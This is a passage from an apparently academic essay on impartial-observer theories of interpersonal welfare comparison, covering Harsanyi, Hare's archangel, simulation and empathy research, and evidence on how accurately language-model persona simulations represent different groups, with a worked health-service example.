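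Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, separate the two kinds of chance. The observer faces an imaginary lottery over identities, and the person she becomes faces a real lottery over outcomes. The independence axiom says, roughly, that if someone prefers one prospect to another, they still prefer it when we mix each with the same chance of a third. Grant and colleagues apply this axiom to the observer only for lotteries over identities, and to individuals only for lotteries over outcomes. Harsanyi had applied it to mixtures of both kinds at once, which forces the observer to treat the two kinds of chance as interchangeable.

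With acceptance and this weaker form of independence, they derive a more general formula:

V(z, ℓ) = Σ z_j φ_j(U_j(ℓ))

Here z_j is the chance of being person j, ℓ is the lottery over outcomes, U_j(ℓ) is j's expected utility from it, and each φ_j is an increasing function. If every φ_j is a straight line, the formula reduces to Harsanyi's. If every φ_j is concave, so each extra unit of expected utility adds less than the one before, the observer prefers real chances in life to accidents of birth.

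For the kidney patients, let having the machine be worth 1 and lacking it 0, and let φ be the square root. Giving the machine to the first patient is then worth ½ × √1 + ½ × √0 = 0.5 to the observer. A coin toss gives each patient an expected utility of 0.5, so it is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, and the observer now prefers it.

A concave φ also favors equality when no real lottery is involved. If we take the square root of each common-scale figure before averaging, X scores 2.34, Y scores 2.40 and Z scores 2.25. Y scores highest because the square root shrinks Ana's gain at the top of the scale more than it shrinks the losses at the bottom.

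The general formula also allows for differences in how people cope with risk. The two patients might be equally well off with the machine and equally badly off without it, but one may find uncertainty much harder to bear. An observer who has to face the coin toss might reasonably prefer to face it as the calmer patient. Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between facing it as one patient or the other, but an observer with different φ functions for different people need not be.

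Harsanyi has a point about the coin. Someone who cares only about her own prospects gains nothing from the toss, so an observer who prefers it must also care about fairness, and ignorance of her identity doesn't explain why she would. But the patient who goes without treatment was never going to be the other patient, so the imaginary lottery gave him no real chance of treatment, whereas a coin toss would have. It seems reasonable for a judge to care about that difference, and Grant and colleagues show that she can do so while still applying expected utility to each kind of lottery.

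### Do the utilities measure welfare?

So far the observer's preferences among gambles have matched the welfare figures on the common scale. Amartya Sen argued from 1976 that Harsanyi's assumptions don't guarantee this match, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. The axioms of expected utility concern only which gambles someone prefers. A utility function is one way of representing those preferences, and it need not measure welfare.

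Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark illustrate this with algebra in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*. If each person's welfare is the cube of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, then ranking options by the sum of utilities is the same as ranking them by the sum of the cube roots of welfare. The preferences are identical under both descriptions, but a utilitarian adds up welfare, not its cube roots.

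The same thing can happen in the health service example. Suppose the common scale gives everyone's true welfare, but everyone, including the observer, is a little cautious and judges gambles by the average square root of welfare. Ana's choices would hardly change, since she would need a 62 percent chance of X, instead of 60 percent, to give up Y. The observer would need about a 71 percent chance of being Ana under X, instead of 62 percent, to give up the certainty of being Ana under Z. She would still satisfy all four of Harsanyi's assumptions, but averaging the square roots would now lead her to choose Y.

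So in the theorem, the observer's attitude to inequality depends on her attitude to risk. If she is neutral about risks to welfare, she ranks options by total welfare. If she is cautious about them, she gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism.

In the volume that Fleurbaey and colleagues edited, the economist John Roemer concludes that Harsanyi's observer is not a utilitarian. His example has two people who are exactly alike, Alicia and Bogdan. Alicia's welfare is the square root of any cash she receives for sure. When she faces a gamble, her welfare is the square root of the *expected* cash, perhaps because she usually feels low and the excitement cheers her up. A coin toss between 100 and nothing therefore gives her a welfare of about 7.1, although receiving 100 for sure would give her 10 and receiving nothing would give her 0, an average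 of 5. She always prefers the gamble with more expected cash, so her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility can be the amount of cash.

The observer now has 100 in cash to divide between them. If she weights their utilities equally, she doesn't care how she divides it, because the total cash is always 100. But total welfare is 10 if one of them gets everything and about 14.1 if they share equally, so a utilitarian would divide it equally. Harsanyi could reply that Alicia's excitement is part of what she gets from the gamble, and that Roemer should have included it in the outcomes. That reply would not help with the cautious observer, who gets no thrill from gambling.

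Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, questions the objection's assumption that welfare already has a definite scale that utility could fail to match. She compares welfare to the size of cubic packages. We can easily tell which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Similarly, we may know that Y is better for Ana than Z, and X better than Y, without there being any fact about whether the step from Z to Y is one and a half times the step from Y to X.

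On this view, Harsanyi gave the vague word "welfare" a precise meaning, which was not a mistake. Some physicists similarly decided that "mass" would mean rest mass after relativity showed that the word could refer to two different quantities. Greaves does accept a separate objection, that we can't tell from a person's own gambles how that person's scale compares with anyone else's. This means Harsanyi has established at most a *weighted* sum of welfare.

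Sen would say that we can grasp welfare apart from gambles, through introspection. Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, argues that some natural hypotheses lead to a different measure of welfare, which still requires only evidence about how people rank things. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several other ways to measure welfare. In one of them, health economists ask how many years in poorer health would be as good as one year in better health, which assumes that the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare of its years. Since each method makes a contestable assumption, Greaves is probably right that the ordinary meaning of "welfare" doesn't single out one of them.

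But a definition of welfare doesn't settle how much the health service should count a gain for Ana against a loss for Chidi. If we define welfare by people's choices between gambles, someone who wants to give priority to the badly off can ask why those choices should also decide how we trade off one person's life against another's. Harsanyi has to answer that moral judgment really is like a gamble over whose life one will lead, which his critics doubt.

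### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 paper also proves a separate result, the aggregation theorem, in which nobody imagines being anyone else. It assumes that each person's preferences over uncertain prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the moral ranking does too, and that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, they are morally equal. The moral ranking must then order prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The third assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose one coin toss decides whether two patients are both cured or both left ill, and another decides which one of them is cured. Each patient has the same chance either way, so the assumption makes the two prospects equally good, even though the second is certain to leave one patient cured and the other ill. The theorem doesn't make the weights equal, and Sen and Weymark's objection applies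 to it too.

### When the number of people can change

Harsanyi's formula is an average, while Vickrey had a total in mind. If the same number of people exist whatever we choose, both rank the options the same way, because dividing every total by the same n leaves their order unchanged. The rankings can differ when a decision affects how many people there will be.

Suppose that under X a fourth person, Dara, could also exist, with a welfare of 4, and that this would not affect anyone else. Zero on the scale marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Adding Dara raises the total from 20 to 24 but lowers the average from 6.67 to 6. An observer with an equal chance of being anyone who exists would prefer that Dara not exist, even though Dara's life would be good and nobody else would be worse off.

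Judging outcomes by their average has stranger consequences too. If everyone's life were dreadful, at −10, adding people whose lives were also bad, at −5, would raise the average, so the observer would favour adding them. And if the average covers everyone who has ever lived, whether it is better that Dara is born depends on how well off the ancient Egyptians were. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk connect this "Egyptology" objection with a principle they call separability, which says that the choice between two outcomes should not depend on how well off unaffected people are.

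We could avoid these results by giving the observer a chance of not existing. If there are ten possible people, and never existing counts as zero, her prospects are worth 20/10 = 2 without Dara and 24/10 = 2.4 with Dara. She will now always prefer the larger total. But many philosophers doubt that we can compare a life with never existing. We also can't work out where zero is from the observer's preferences between lives. If we subtract 5 from everyone's figure, her choices between lives stay the same, but the total becomes 5 without Dara and 4 with Dara, so the smaller population now has the larger total. Ranking populations by their totals also leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members flourish.

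The choice between average and total welfare therefore depends on whom we include in the lottery. The observer can't decide this for us, because we have to settle whom she might turn out to be before we can ask what she would prefer.

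## Taking up another person's point of view

Harsanyi's observer compares being Ana under one program with being Ben under another, so she has to know what each is like. She could start with Ben's symptoms and his ranking of the programs, but fuller knowledge would include how the illness feels to him and how strong each of his desires is. Hare argued that knowing all this about Ben would give anyone new preferences.

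### Hare's archangel

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tries to show what his archangel, whose knowledge and powers of thought are superhuman, would have to prefer. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, lays out the argument with an example. Two students, John and Mary, are waiting for their professor at his office. The weather is beautiful and he would like to cycle in, but they dislike waiting and would like him to drive. Suppose his preference for cycling has a strength of 4, John's preference against it has a strength of 3, and Mary's has a strength of 2. (Hare more or less takes it for granted that we can measure these strengths on one scale.)

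1. Moral judgments are universal. If the professor says that he ought to cycle, he must say the same about an exactly similar situation in which he is the one waiting, with John's character and desires, and about another in which he has Mary's.
2. He imagines those situations and realizes that in John's place he would be against the cycling with a strength of 3, and in Mary's with a strength of 2.
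3. Because he fully knows this, he now acquires preferences of the same strengths about what should happen in those situations. The philosopher Allan Gibbard named this step Conditional Reflection.
4. All three preferences are now the professor's own, so he balances them as he would balance any competing wishes of his. Since 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, he drives.

The archangel does this for everyone an act affects, so he has one large set of preferences to balance. Like preference utilitarians, he concludes that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, weighted by their strength. Harsanyi reached a similar result with an observer who, unlike the archangel, chooses as if she didn't know who she was.

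### Knowing a desire without acquiring it

Many critics reject the third step. We can know that someone wants something without wanting anything ourselves, so they see no reason why the professor's knowledge should change his preferences.

Hare's answer depends on the word "I", which he thought was partly prescriptive. When I call someone "I", I pick him out and also express a special concern for what he wants. If someone tells me that I am about to take the place of a man who is being mistreated, and that I will hate it as much as he does, I already don't want it to happen.

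That is plausible for pain, but Rabinowicz points out that it fails for preferences we think corrupt. If I were a sadist, I would want to hurt people, but knowing this doesn't make me want my sadistic self to get his way. Rabinowicz suggests qualifying the principle, and perhaps treating it as a rational requirement for people who are at ease with themselves instead of a truth about the meaning of "I". But if the archangel may disregard preferences he considers corrupt, which preferences count depends partly on his own values, and a second archangel with different values could reach a different verdict.

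Bas van Fraassen gave a well-known defense of a similar principle for beliefs. He showed that someone who violates it will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose her money, provided she thinks the imagined situation has some chance of coming about. Rabinowicz once hoped to defend Conditional Reflection in the same way, but there is no chance that the professor will come to occupy exactly John's position, so nobody can exploit him for ignoring what he would want there.

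Even if the principle is true, it gives the professor less than sympathy. He acquires a concern about what happens to *himself* in an imaginary case. A swindler could have the same concern, sincerely preferring that nobody cheat him if he were in his victim's position, and still cheat her because he is not in it.

### Preferences that never meet

The swindler's excuse points to a gap in the fourth step, which G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson noticed in the 1980s. When my own wishes conflict, they are about the same situation, but the professor's wishes are about different ones. He wants to cycle in the actual situation, and he wants the professor not to cycle in two imaginary situations, one where he is John and one where he is Mary. Cycling in the actual situation therefore frustrates none of these preferences.

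Hare replies that a moral judgment has to prescribe the same thing for all three situations. The professor can therefore extend his strongest preference to the other two situations and check whether it outweighs the student's preference in each. This gives the utilitarian answer when one student is waiting, but not when two are, because the professor's 4 outweighs John's 3 in one situation and Mary's 2 in the other. The students' preferences together outweigh his, but the test compares his with each of theirs separately.

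Persson proposed that the professor pretend not to know which of the three situations is real and treat them as equally likely, as in Harsanyi's lottery. The average is then −1/3, so the professor drives. Hare didn't want his argument to depend on make-believe, and Rabinowicz agrees, writing "pretence in, pretence out".

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg tried another repair. The professor starts with preferences of +4, −3 and −2 about the three situations and needs a single value, x, for all of them. They suggest that he should change his preferences as little as possible. The answer then depends on how he measures the change. Rabinowicz discusses three measures, which give the following results for the professor:

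| What he minimizes | x | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the summed squares of the changes | −1/3 | Drive |
| Sum of the changes | −2 | Drive |
| Largest single change | +1/2 | Cycle |

Only the first measure always yields the average, as utilitarianism requires. But it also gives extra weight to large changes. This looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians don't share, and Rabinowicz admits he can't explain it.

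Rabinowicz prefers a suggestion by Daniel Elstein. The professor first turns each of his three preferences into a provisional moral reason that applies in all three situations. The reasons, with strengths 4, −3 and −2, now add up to −1 in each situation. This is closer to what Hare had in mind, but Rabinowicz doesn't know what justifies turning each preference into a moral reason before the professor has reached a moral judgment. Someone who already cared about John and Mary would readily take that step. That suggests the argument needs sympathy as a premise and can't derive it from knowledge alone.

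### Who is judging?

The philosopher Zeno Vendler thought that the preferences had conflicted all along. He argued that when the professor imagines being John, the professor imagines this world from John's point of view, not a different world in which he has become John. The "I" that moves from one point of view to another is only an empty frame for experiences. On this view, all three preferences are about the same situation.

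But this undermines the third step. I care about what would happen to me in other circumstances because it would happen to *me*, this particular person. As Rabinowicz says, that concern doesn't obviously extend to an empty frame filled with John's experiences. So if the thought experiment is about the professor, his preferences don't conflict, and if it is about John, the professor's concern for himself gives him no reason to adopt John's preferences.

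In 1961, Jerome Rothenberg raised a related problem for Harsanyi's observer. Suppose she takes on Ana's tastes completely to judge Ana's life, then Ben's to judge his. Each time, she judges as that person would. Is there enough of her left to say that *she* prefers one life to the other?

Mongin thinks Harsanyi can avoid the problem, because his observer deduces what she would want under the influences that shaped Ana or Ben and never has to enter either mind. The resulting preference is plainly the observer's own. This reading assumes that who someone is doesn't depend on what they prefer, so that Ana could have had Ben's tastes and still been Ana. The assumption seems fine for a taste in food, but it's less clear that it holds for a religious conviction that has shaped someone's whole life.

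It is also unclear what a preference for being someone else could be. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, imagine that Makena prefers being Makena and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish. The second option can't be a world where Makena is identical to Laurence, since she knows that no such world is possible. Matthew Adler suggests that she merely believes that Makena eating meat is better off than Laurence eating fish, but this doesn't help anyone who wants to explain being better off in terms of preferences. Alex Voorhoeve suggests asking what she would prefer to learn about herself if she had forgotten who she was, but he worries that if Makena's and Laurence's preferences were different enough, someone with Makena's preferences couldn't turn out to be Laurence.

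Greaves and Lederman think the puzzle is a version of an old one. John Perry described a shopper who knows that someone in the supermarket is spilling sugar but doesn't realize that he is that person. When he finds out, he straightens the sack in his cart. He has learned where *he* is in a scene he already knew about. If beliefs can locate a person in the world like this, so can preferences. Formally, Makena ranks pairs of a possible world and a person, much as Harsanyi's observer does. She can do this without forgetting who she is, just as a sick person can prefer being well without forgetting her illness.

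This answers the charge that extended preferences are incoherent. But Makena could have such a preference while knowing almost nothing about Laurence's life, and a judge needs to know more.

### Lives that don't fit in one mind

David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, gave reasons to doubt that a judge could have first-hand knowledge of every life she compares. They were criticizing the theory that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully appreciated all the lives she could lead. The problem is at least as serious for a judge who has to appreciate the lives of several people.

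Sobel's example is an Amish person who has never known any other way of life. Someone who has lived in a city can move to an Amish community, but she can't find out what it is like to live there having known nothing else. Similarly, if Ben has been ill since birth, a judge who remembers being healthy will constantly notice what he lacks. Ben may not notice it, and not noticing is part of what his life is like. Rosati adds that appreciating a life can depend on a person's character as well as her past experience. A judge may have to lose the traits that let her appreciate one life to gain those she needs to appreciate another.

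One proposed fix is for the judge to live the lives one after another. This works if she can start with the lives that depend on not having experienced others. But if two lives each depend on not having experienced the other, no order works.

Another approach is to make her forget each life before she starts the next and give her back all the memories at the end. Her memories of other lives then can't affect how she experiences each one, but they still affect her comparison, because she makes it after they return. She remembers being content as the Amish villager, and she now also knows what the villager was missing. She might find that contentment enviable or naive, but either way she is reacting as someone who has lived both lives. It is hard to see why we should trust her reaction over that of someone who has lived only one.

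These arguments weaken the case for Firth's omnipercipient observer, who has to imagine everything vividly at once. They matter less for a judge who relies on other people's testimony. She could read what the villager and the city dweller each wrote at the time, without having lived either life. She would still have to decide how one person's "content" compares with another's, but some comparisons would be easy. For example, she wouldn't need to have lived without electricity to see that a villager's untreated broken leg is worse for him than a delayed train is for a commuter.

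### Simulating people or theorizing about them

A judge who relies on testimony has to infer what people's lives are like from what they say and do. Philosophers of mind have two main accounts of how we make such inferences. According to the "theory" account, we apply generalizations about how people think and feel. According to the "simulation" account, we use our own minds as models. We pretend to have the other person's beliefs and desires and see what we decide or feel as a result.

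In *Sympathy, Simulation, and the Impartial Spectator*, Robert Gordon (1995) defends a demanding kind of simulation. When I simulate Ben, "I" should refer to Ben within the pretense, which is close to Vendler's change of perspective. I shouldn't ask what *I* would feel in Ben's place and then assume he feels the same.

In *Simulation and Interpersonal Utility*, Alvin Goldman (1995) applies simulation to comparisons between people. A judge can imagine Ana losing her program, then imagine Ben losing his, and notice which feels worse. Both feelings occur in the judge's own mind, so she can compare them as she compares two of her own headaches. But the comparison is accurate only if Ana's and Ben's minds turn similar circumstances into feelings of similar strength. If Ben feels everything twice as intensely as other people do, the judge will miss it. Goldman answers that such judgments can be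 justified if the process is in fact reliable, which depends on how alike people's minds are. That is an empirical question that more simulation can't settle.

Smith's spectator judges other people's lives by simulating them, while Harsanyi's observer, as Mongin reads him, uses psychological theory. A theorist can judge lives she could never reenact, such as an innocent life after she has lost her own innocence. But she needs psychological laws that nobody has, including laws about how strongly different people feel. A sensible judge would use both methods, simulating people who are like her and relying on theory and testimony for the rest.

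### Imagining compared with asking

Most people expect that trying to see things from another person's point of view will help them understand that person. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described tests of this kind of understanding to 336 people. About two-thirds predicted that participants told to put themselves in the other person's shoes would do better than participants given no such instruction.

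The psychologists then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants judged strangers from pictures or short videos. They identified emotions from faces, eyes or postures, told real smiles from fake ones, or decided who was lying. In the next nine, they mostly predicted how a partner, or a stranger they had just met, would rate things such as activities, jokes, art and opinions. Participants who had to imagine the other person's perspective reported trying harder to do so in the first group of experiments, and took longer over their answers. Across all 25 experiments, they were slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32).

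This is weak evidence that imagining does harm. Most of the individual experiments found no significant difference. On the fake-smile test, imagining made people significantly worse in one experiment and significantly better in another. The control groups were also trying to work out what someone else thought or felt, so the experiments tested only the effect of extra, deliberate effort.

In a separate task, imagining did make people less egocentric. They were less likely to assume that a girl who had left the room would know that her sister had moved her violin. This didn't help elsewhere because, as Eyal and colleagues point out, assuming other people are like us is often a good guess. In an earlier study, married people would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had simply given their own. People who stop projecting need a more accurate basis for their guesses, and imagining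 doesn't give them one.

The last experiment compared imagining a partner's point of view with asking about it. One member of each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, predicted how the other would rate 20 statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the time asking their partner about all or half of the statements. They heard the answers only in conversation, so they still had to guess the exact ratings.

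| What the predictor did first | Exact predictions out of 20 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 1.46 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 1.71 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 0.88 |

The imaginers' errors were significantly larger than the control group's, although the difference in exact predictions could easily have been chance. Those who had asked did clearly better on both measures, but they were not reliably more confident than the rest. On average, participants thought they had got nearly 14 predictions exactly right, when the true figure was about 6.

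Participants who asked about half of the statements also did better only on that half. We would expect this, because the psychologists had chosen largely unrelated statements, but it means that the askers had learned some of their partners' opinions without becoming better judges of their partners in general. The exact size of the benefit is also uncertain, because each group had only about 20 couples.

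Later work also gives little reason to think that imagining another person's point of view helps us judge their thoughts and feelings accurately. In three preregistered experiments, Erle and Funk tested whether a related task, taking another person's visual standpoint, helps people recognize emotions. It made them only slightly more accurate and no faster. *Through a Looking Glass Darkly*, a review of research on how we read other minds, predicts that imagining will improve accuracy only in very specific circumstances and recommends asking the person instead.

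Simulation may work better when the judge has the same experience as the other person. Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed how someone had reacted to a series of emotive pictures. They were much more accurate when they saw the pictures themselves than when they watched a video of the person's face. But this method has limits, as Sobel would expect. A sighted person who walks around a room blindfolded learns something about suddenly losing her sight but little about having been blind all her life.

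A health service that wants to understand Ben should therefore start by talking to him rather than asking its officials to imagine his day. He may mislead them, or not know what he wants, but he can probably judge which program he wants better than they can. But he can't judge any better than they can whether he wants it more than Chidi wants Y.

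## Whether a language model can represent everyone equally well

Talking to everyone is feasible when a decision affects three people, but a real health service may affect millions, many of whom will never answer a questionnaire. A cheap alternative is persona simulation, in which a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) is asked to answer as a described person or group would. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that such a model might offer a "view from everywhere", because its training text comes from so many kinds of people. That view would be fair only if the model represented them all about equally well.

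### From a label to a long interview

The simplest way to make a model stand in for someone is to put a demographic label in the prompt, such as "a 62-year-old woman from Busan who finished high school". A researcher can also write a biography, or supply things a real person has said, such as the transcript of a long interview or a record of past answers. People often call a simulation of one individual a digital twin. Finally, researchers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on real people's answers.

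Early studies prompted models with demographic labels. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) recounts that Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon sampling" and reported that suitably prompted models reproduced the spread of answers in different groups. Santurkar and colleagues then compared models' opinions with those of sixty US demographic groups and found a mismatch with every group, even when they prompted the models to answer as members of that group.

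In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured how much richer information helps. An AI voice interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys, games and experiments, and answered the test questions again two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each participant's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

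| What the model had to go on | Answers matching the participant's |
|---|---|
| Demographic label | 60.4% |
| Short biography by the participant | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| *The participant's own answers two weeks later* | *79.5%* |

Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59.3 percent of the time, so the label added almost nothing to accuracy. The interview added a lot, and most of the benefit remained when the researchers removed a random 80 percent of the transcript. Participants themselves changed about one answer in five within two weeks, so 72.8 percent is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

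A test of digital twins, which are language models given a person's survey answers to simulate that person, was less encouraging. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of over 2,000 people for *Twin-2K-500*. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and compared each person's responses with their twin's. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for simulations based on demographics alone and 0.734 for a model with no information about the person.

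The twins captured differences between people somewhat better. Across people, their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.15 for the demographic simulations. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't. If two similar people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4, a demographic simulation might give 3 for both, while their twins give 3 and 5. Both methods are one point off for each person, but only the twins' answers put the two people in the right order.

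The two studies' results differ partly because of the models. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, from April 2025, although several newer models they tested didn't do better. The questions probably matter too. Park and colleagues removed test questions that closely overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answer to about 10% of the questions and gave grounds for inferring it for about another 40%. Peng and colleagues deliberately included unfamiliar situations. A health service would also be asking about an unfamiliar situation if it wanted to predict how people would respond to an untried program.

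### Sounding like a group and choosing as its members would

A model can reproduce a group's vocabulary with little information about its members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, found examples of this in four models from 2023. When they prompted GPT-4 to speak as a Black woman, it began some answers with phrases such as "Hey girl!", and when they prompted it to speak as a white man, it used "Hey buddy". When it was prompted to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned not being able to fully see the crowds at the border.

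Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people to test whether this was a general pattern. For each of 16 identities, they compared the models' free-text answers with answers from people who had the identity and from other people imitating them. When the question was what it is like to live in America with a given identity, the models' answers were closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. The same was true in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, so this doesn't happen only to minorities. The likely reason is that online text rarely states who wrote it. A sighted person may well have written a passage that contains the words "blind person".

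The models' answers for a group also varied less than those of its members. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, which favors typical answers. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, did not solve this, and GPT-4's output became incoherent before it was as varied as people's answers.

Newer models still have trouble matching even a group's average opinion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from national surveys, using six models, including GPT-6-sol, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models missed the real groups' opinions by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. Giving GPT-6-sol a persona's full life story made its answers no more accurate than giving it four demographic facts. When one real group favored a position more than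 another group did, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51. The personas also varied less than real people. On the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options almost half the time, while two real people did so at most 8 percent of the time.

A correct overall average can hide mistakes of this kind. If a model attributes Ana's opinions to Ben's group and Ben's to Ana's, the average may be perfect even though the model has misrepresented both groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) uses separate scores for closeness to each group's answers and for whether the right groups resemble or differ from each other. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median was about 0.83 out of 1 for the first score and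 about 0.06 for the second.

Studies differ on how strongly a persona's identity affects a model's answers, so it is unclear whether developers should increase or reduce the differences between simulated groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that models treat identity as far too informative. Political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in simulated answers. Using the simulations to choose which group to target would have led to the wrong choice in 50 to 72 percent of cases. Yet *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a persona's entire demographic identity moved a model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error. The studies used different prompts and questions, which may explain the contrast.

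Training on surveys seems to help. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a simulator trained this way got the direction of group differences right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for a statistical model. The questions came from the same families of surveys as its training data, so it may do less well on a new subject.

A judge also needs to know how much of one thing a group's members would give up for another. Political scientists study this with conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in several respects at once, such as two would-be immigrants with different skills and countries of origin. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, repeated six such published studies with simulated respondents. All five models closely matched the overall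 popularity of each feature. None passed the test for predicting individuals' choices, and they often misestimated the size of each feature's effect. A model might correctly show that people prefer skilled immigrants but get wrong how they weigh skill against country of origin.

Hung and colleagues used older and cheaper models, so their results don't set a limit on what newer ones can do. But Park and colleagues found a similar weakness with Claude Opus 5.5. In five games where participants divided or risked real money, interviews and surveys didn't make the simulations more accurate, and no simulation beat predicting the average choice. The simulated players were too inclined to maximize their own earnings. This is worrying for anyone who wants a model to stand in for stakeholders, because the games tested how people weigh their own gain against other people's.

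### Unequal accuracy is unequal weight

These errors can change a decision even if the judge treats everyone alike. Suppose the health service adds up how much each person gains compared with their worst program. To put the three people on a common scale, it multiplies Ana's own-scale figures by 5 and leaves Ben's and Chidi's as they are. The totals are then 5 for X, 4.5 for Y and 1.4 for Z, so the service chooses X. The other rows of the table show what happens if the service gets the stakes from a model that makes various mistakes.

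| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| True stakes | **5** | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Ana's stakes 30% too low | 3.5 | **3.6** | 1.4 |
| Everyone's stakes 30% too low | **3.5** | 3.15 | 0.98 |
| Differences in stakes shrunk by 30% | 4.2 | **4.62** | 1.96 |

If the model understates Ana's stakes by 30 percent, her multiplier falls from 5 to 3.5 and the service chooses Y. The model has still counted everyone once and may believe it has weighted them equally, but it has counted each unit of Ana's real welfare as only 0.7 of a unit.

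By contrast, understating everyone's stakes by the same proportion does not change the judgment. A fair judge can therefore tolerate a lot of error if it affects everyone equally.

The last row shows how flattening could change the result. Park and colleagues found that the standard deviation of answers simulated from demographic labels was only 70 percent of that of real answers. Nobody has shown that models compress stakes as much as survey answers. If they did, Ana's multiplier would fall to 4.2, Ben's and Chidi's would rise to 1.4, and Y would win again. For answers simulated from interviews and surveys, the figure was 87 percent. At that level, X would win, but only by 4.65 to 4.55.

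Ana is well off, but real models can also shortchange the poor. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, had four models predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from facts such as income, health and employment. All four did worse than ordinary statistical regression, and their errors were largest for the least satisfied people. Extra income goes with a larger rise in life satisfaction in less developed countries than in more developed ones, but the models predicted nearly the same rise in both. Anyone who used those predictions to divide money between rich and poor countries would give the poor ones too little.

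The models in that study are small and old by now, but Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. The review *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes work in which models reproduced the main result of 77 percent of studies, but only 42 percent of those on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

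Park and colleagues provide the best evidence that this can improve. When the model had only demographic labels, its accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-represented education groups. With interviews and surveys, the gap was 2.7 points, no larger than the gap in how consistently those groups answered the same questions twice. The gap between income groups also shrank, but the gap by religious attendance grew. A service that wants to treat people equally therefore has reason to spend more of its interviewing budget on the people its model represents worst.

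But Ana's and Ben's real answers don't show how her gain compares with his loss, so even a model that got every answer right wouldn't show it.

### People who leave no answers to check

All these tests also rely on people who can answer a survey. Wang and colleagues point out that models are unlikely to represent the 37 percent of the world's population who had never used the internet, or cultures that pass on knowledge mainly by word of mouth. Researchers could interview such people. Park and colleagues used interviews, but their study was entirely in English and paid participants $60 each. A health service would also have to find the people it keeps missing, who may be hard to reach for the same reasons they write little.

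An infant can't give an interview, so no one can check a model's answers against the infant's own. Everything a model has learned about infants comes from text that other people wrote, so the outsider's view that Wang and colleagues warn about is the only one available. A judge can still use indirect evidence, such as crying or what pediatricians know about pain. Doing so is closer to Harsanyi's use of psychological laws than to having a model speak as a baby.

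The same is true of animals. Researchers can test how hard a hen will work to reach a nest or a place to scratch, and they learn more about her from this than from a fluent speech in her voice. The speech may even do harm if people mistake a guess for the hen's own testimony.

We can't yet observe how future people behave. We can be fairly confident that they will want clean water and dislike being ill, but their other preferences will depend partly on what we do now. A model that represents someone born in 2150 is extrapolating from people alive today or earlier, and nobody can correct it in time.

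A more basic problem is that a persona simulation includes only the people someone thought to describe. If the service leaves infants off its list, even a perfectly accurate model of everyone else will give infants' interests no weight.

### Simulating people instead of asking them

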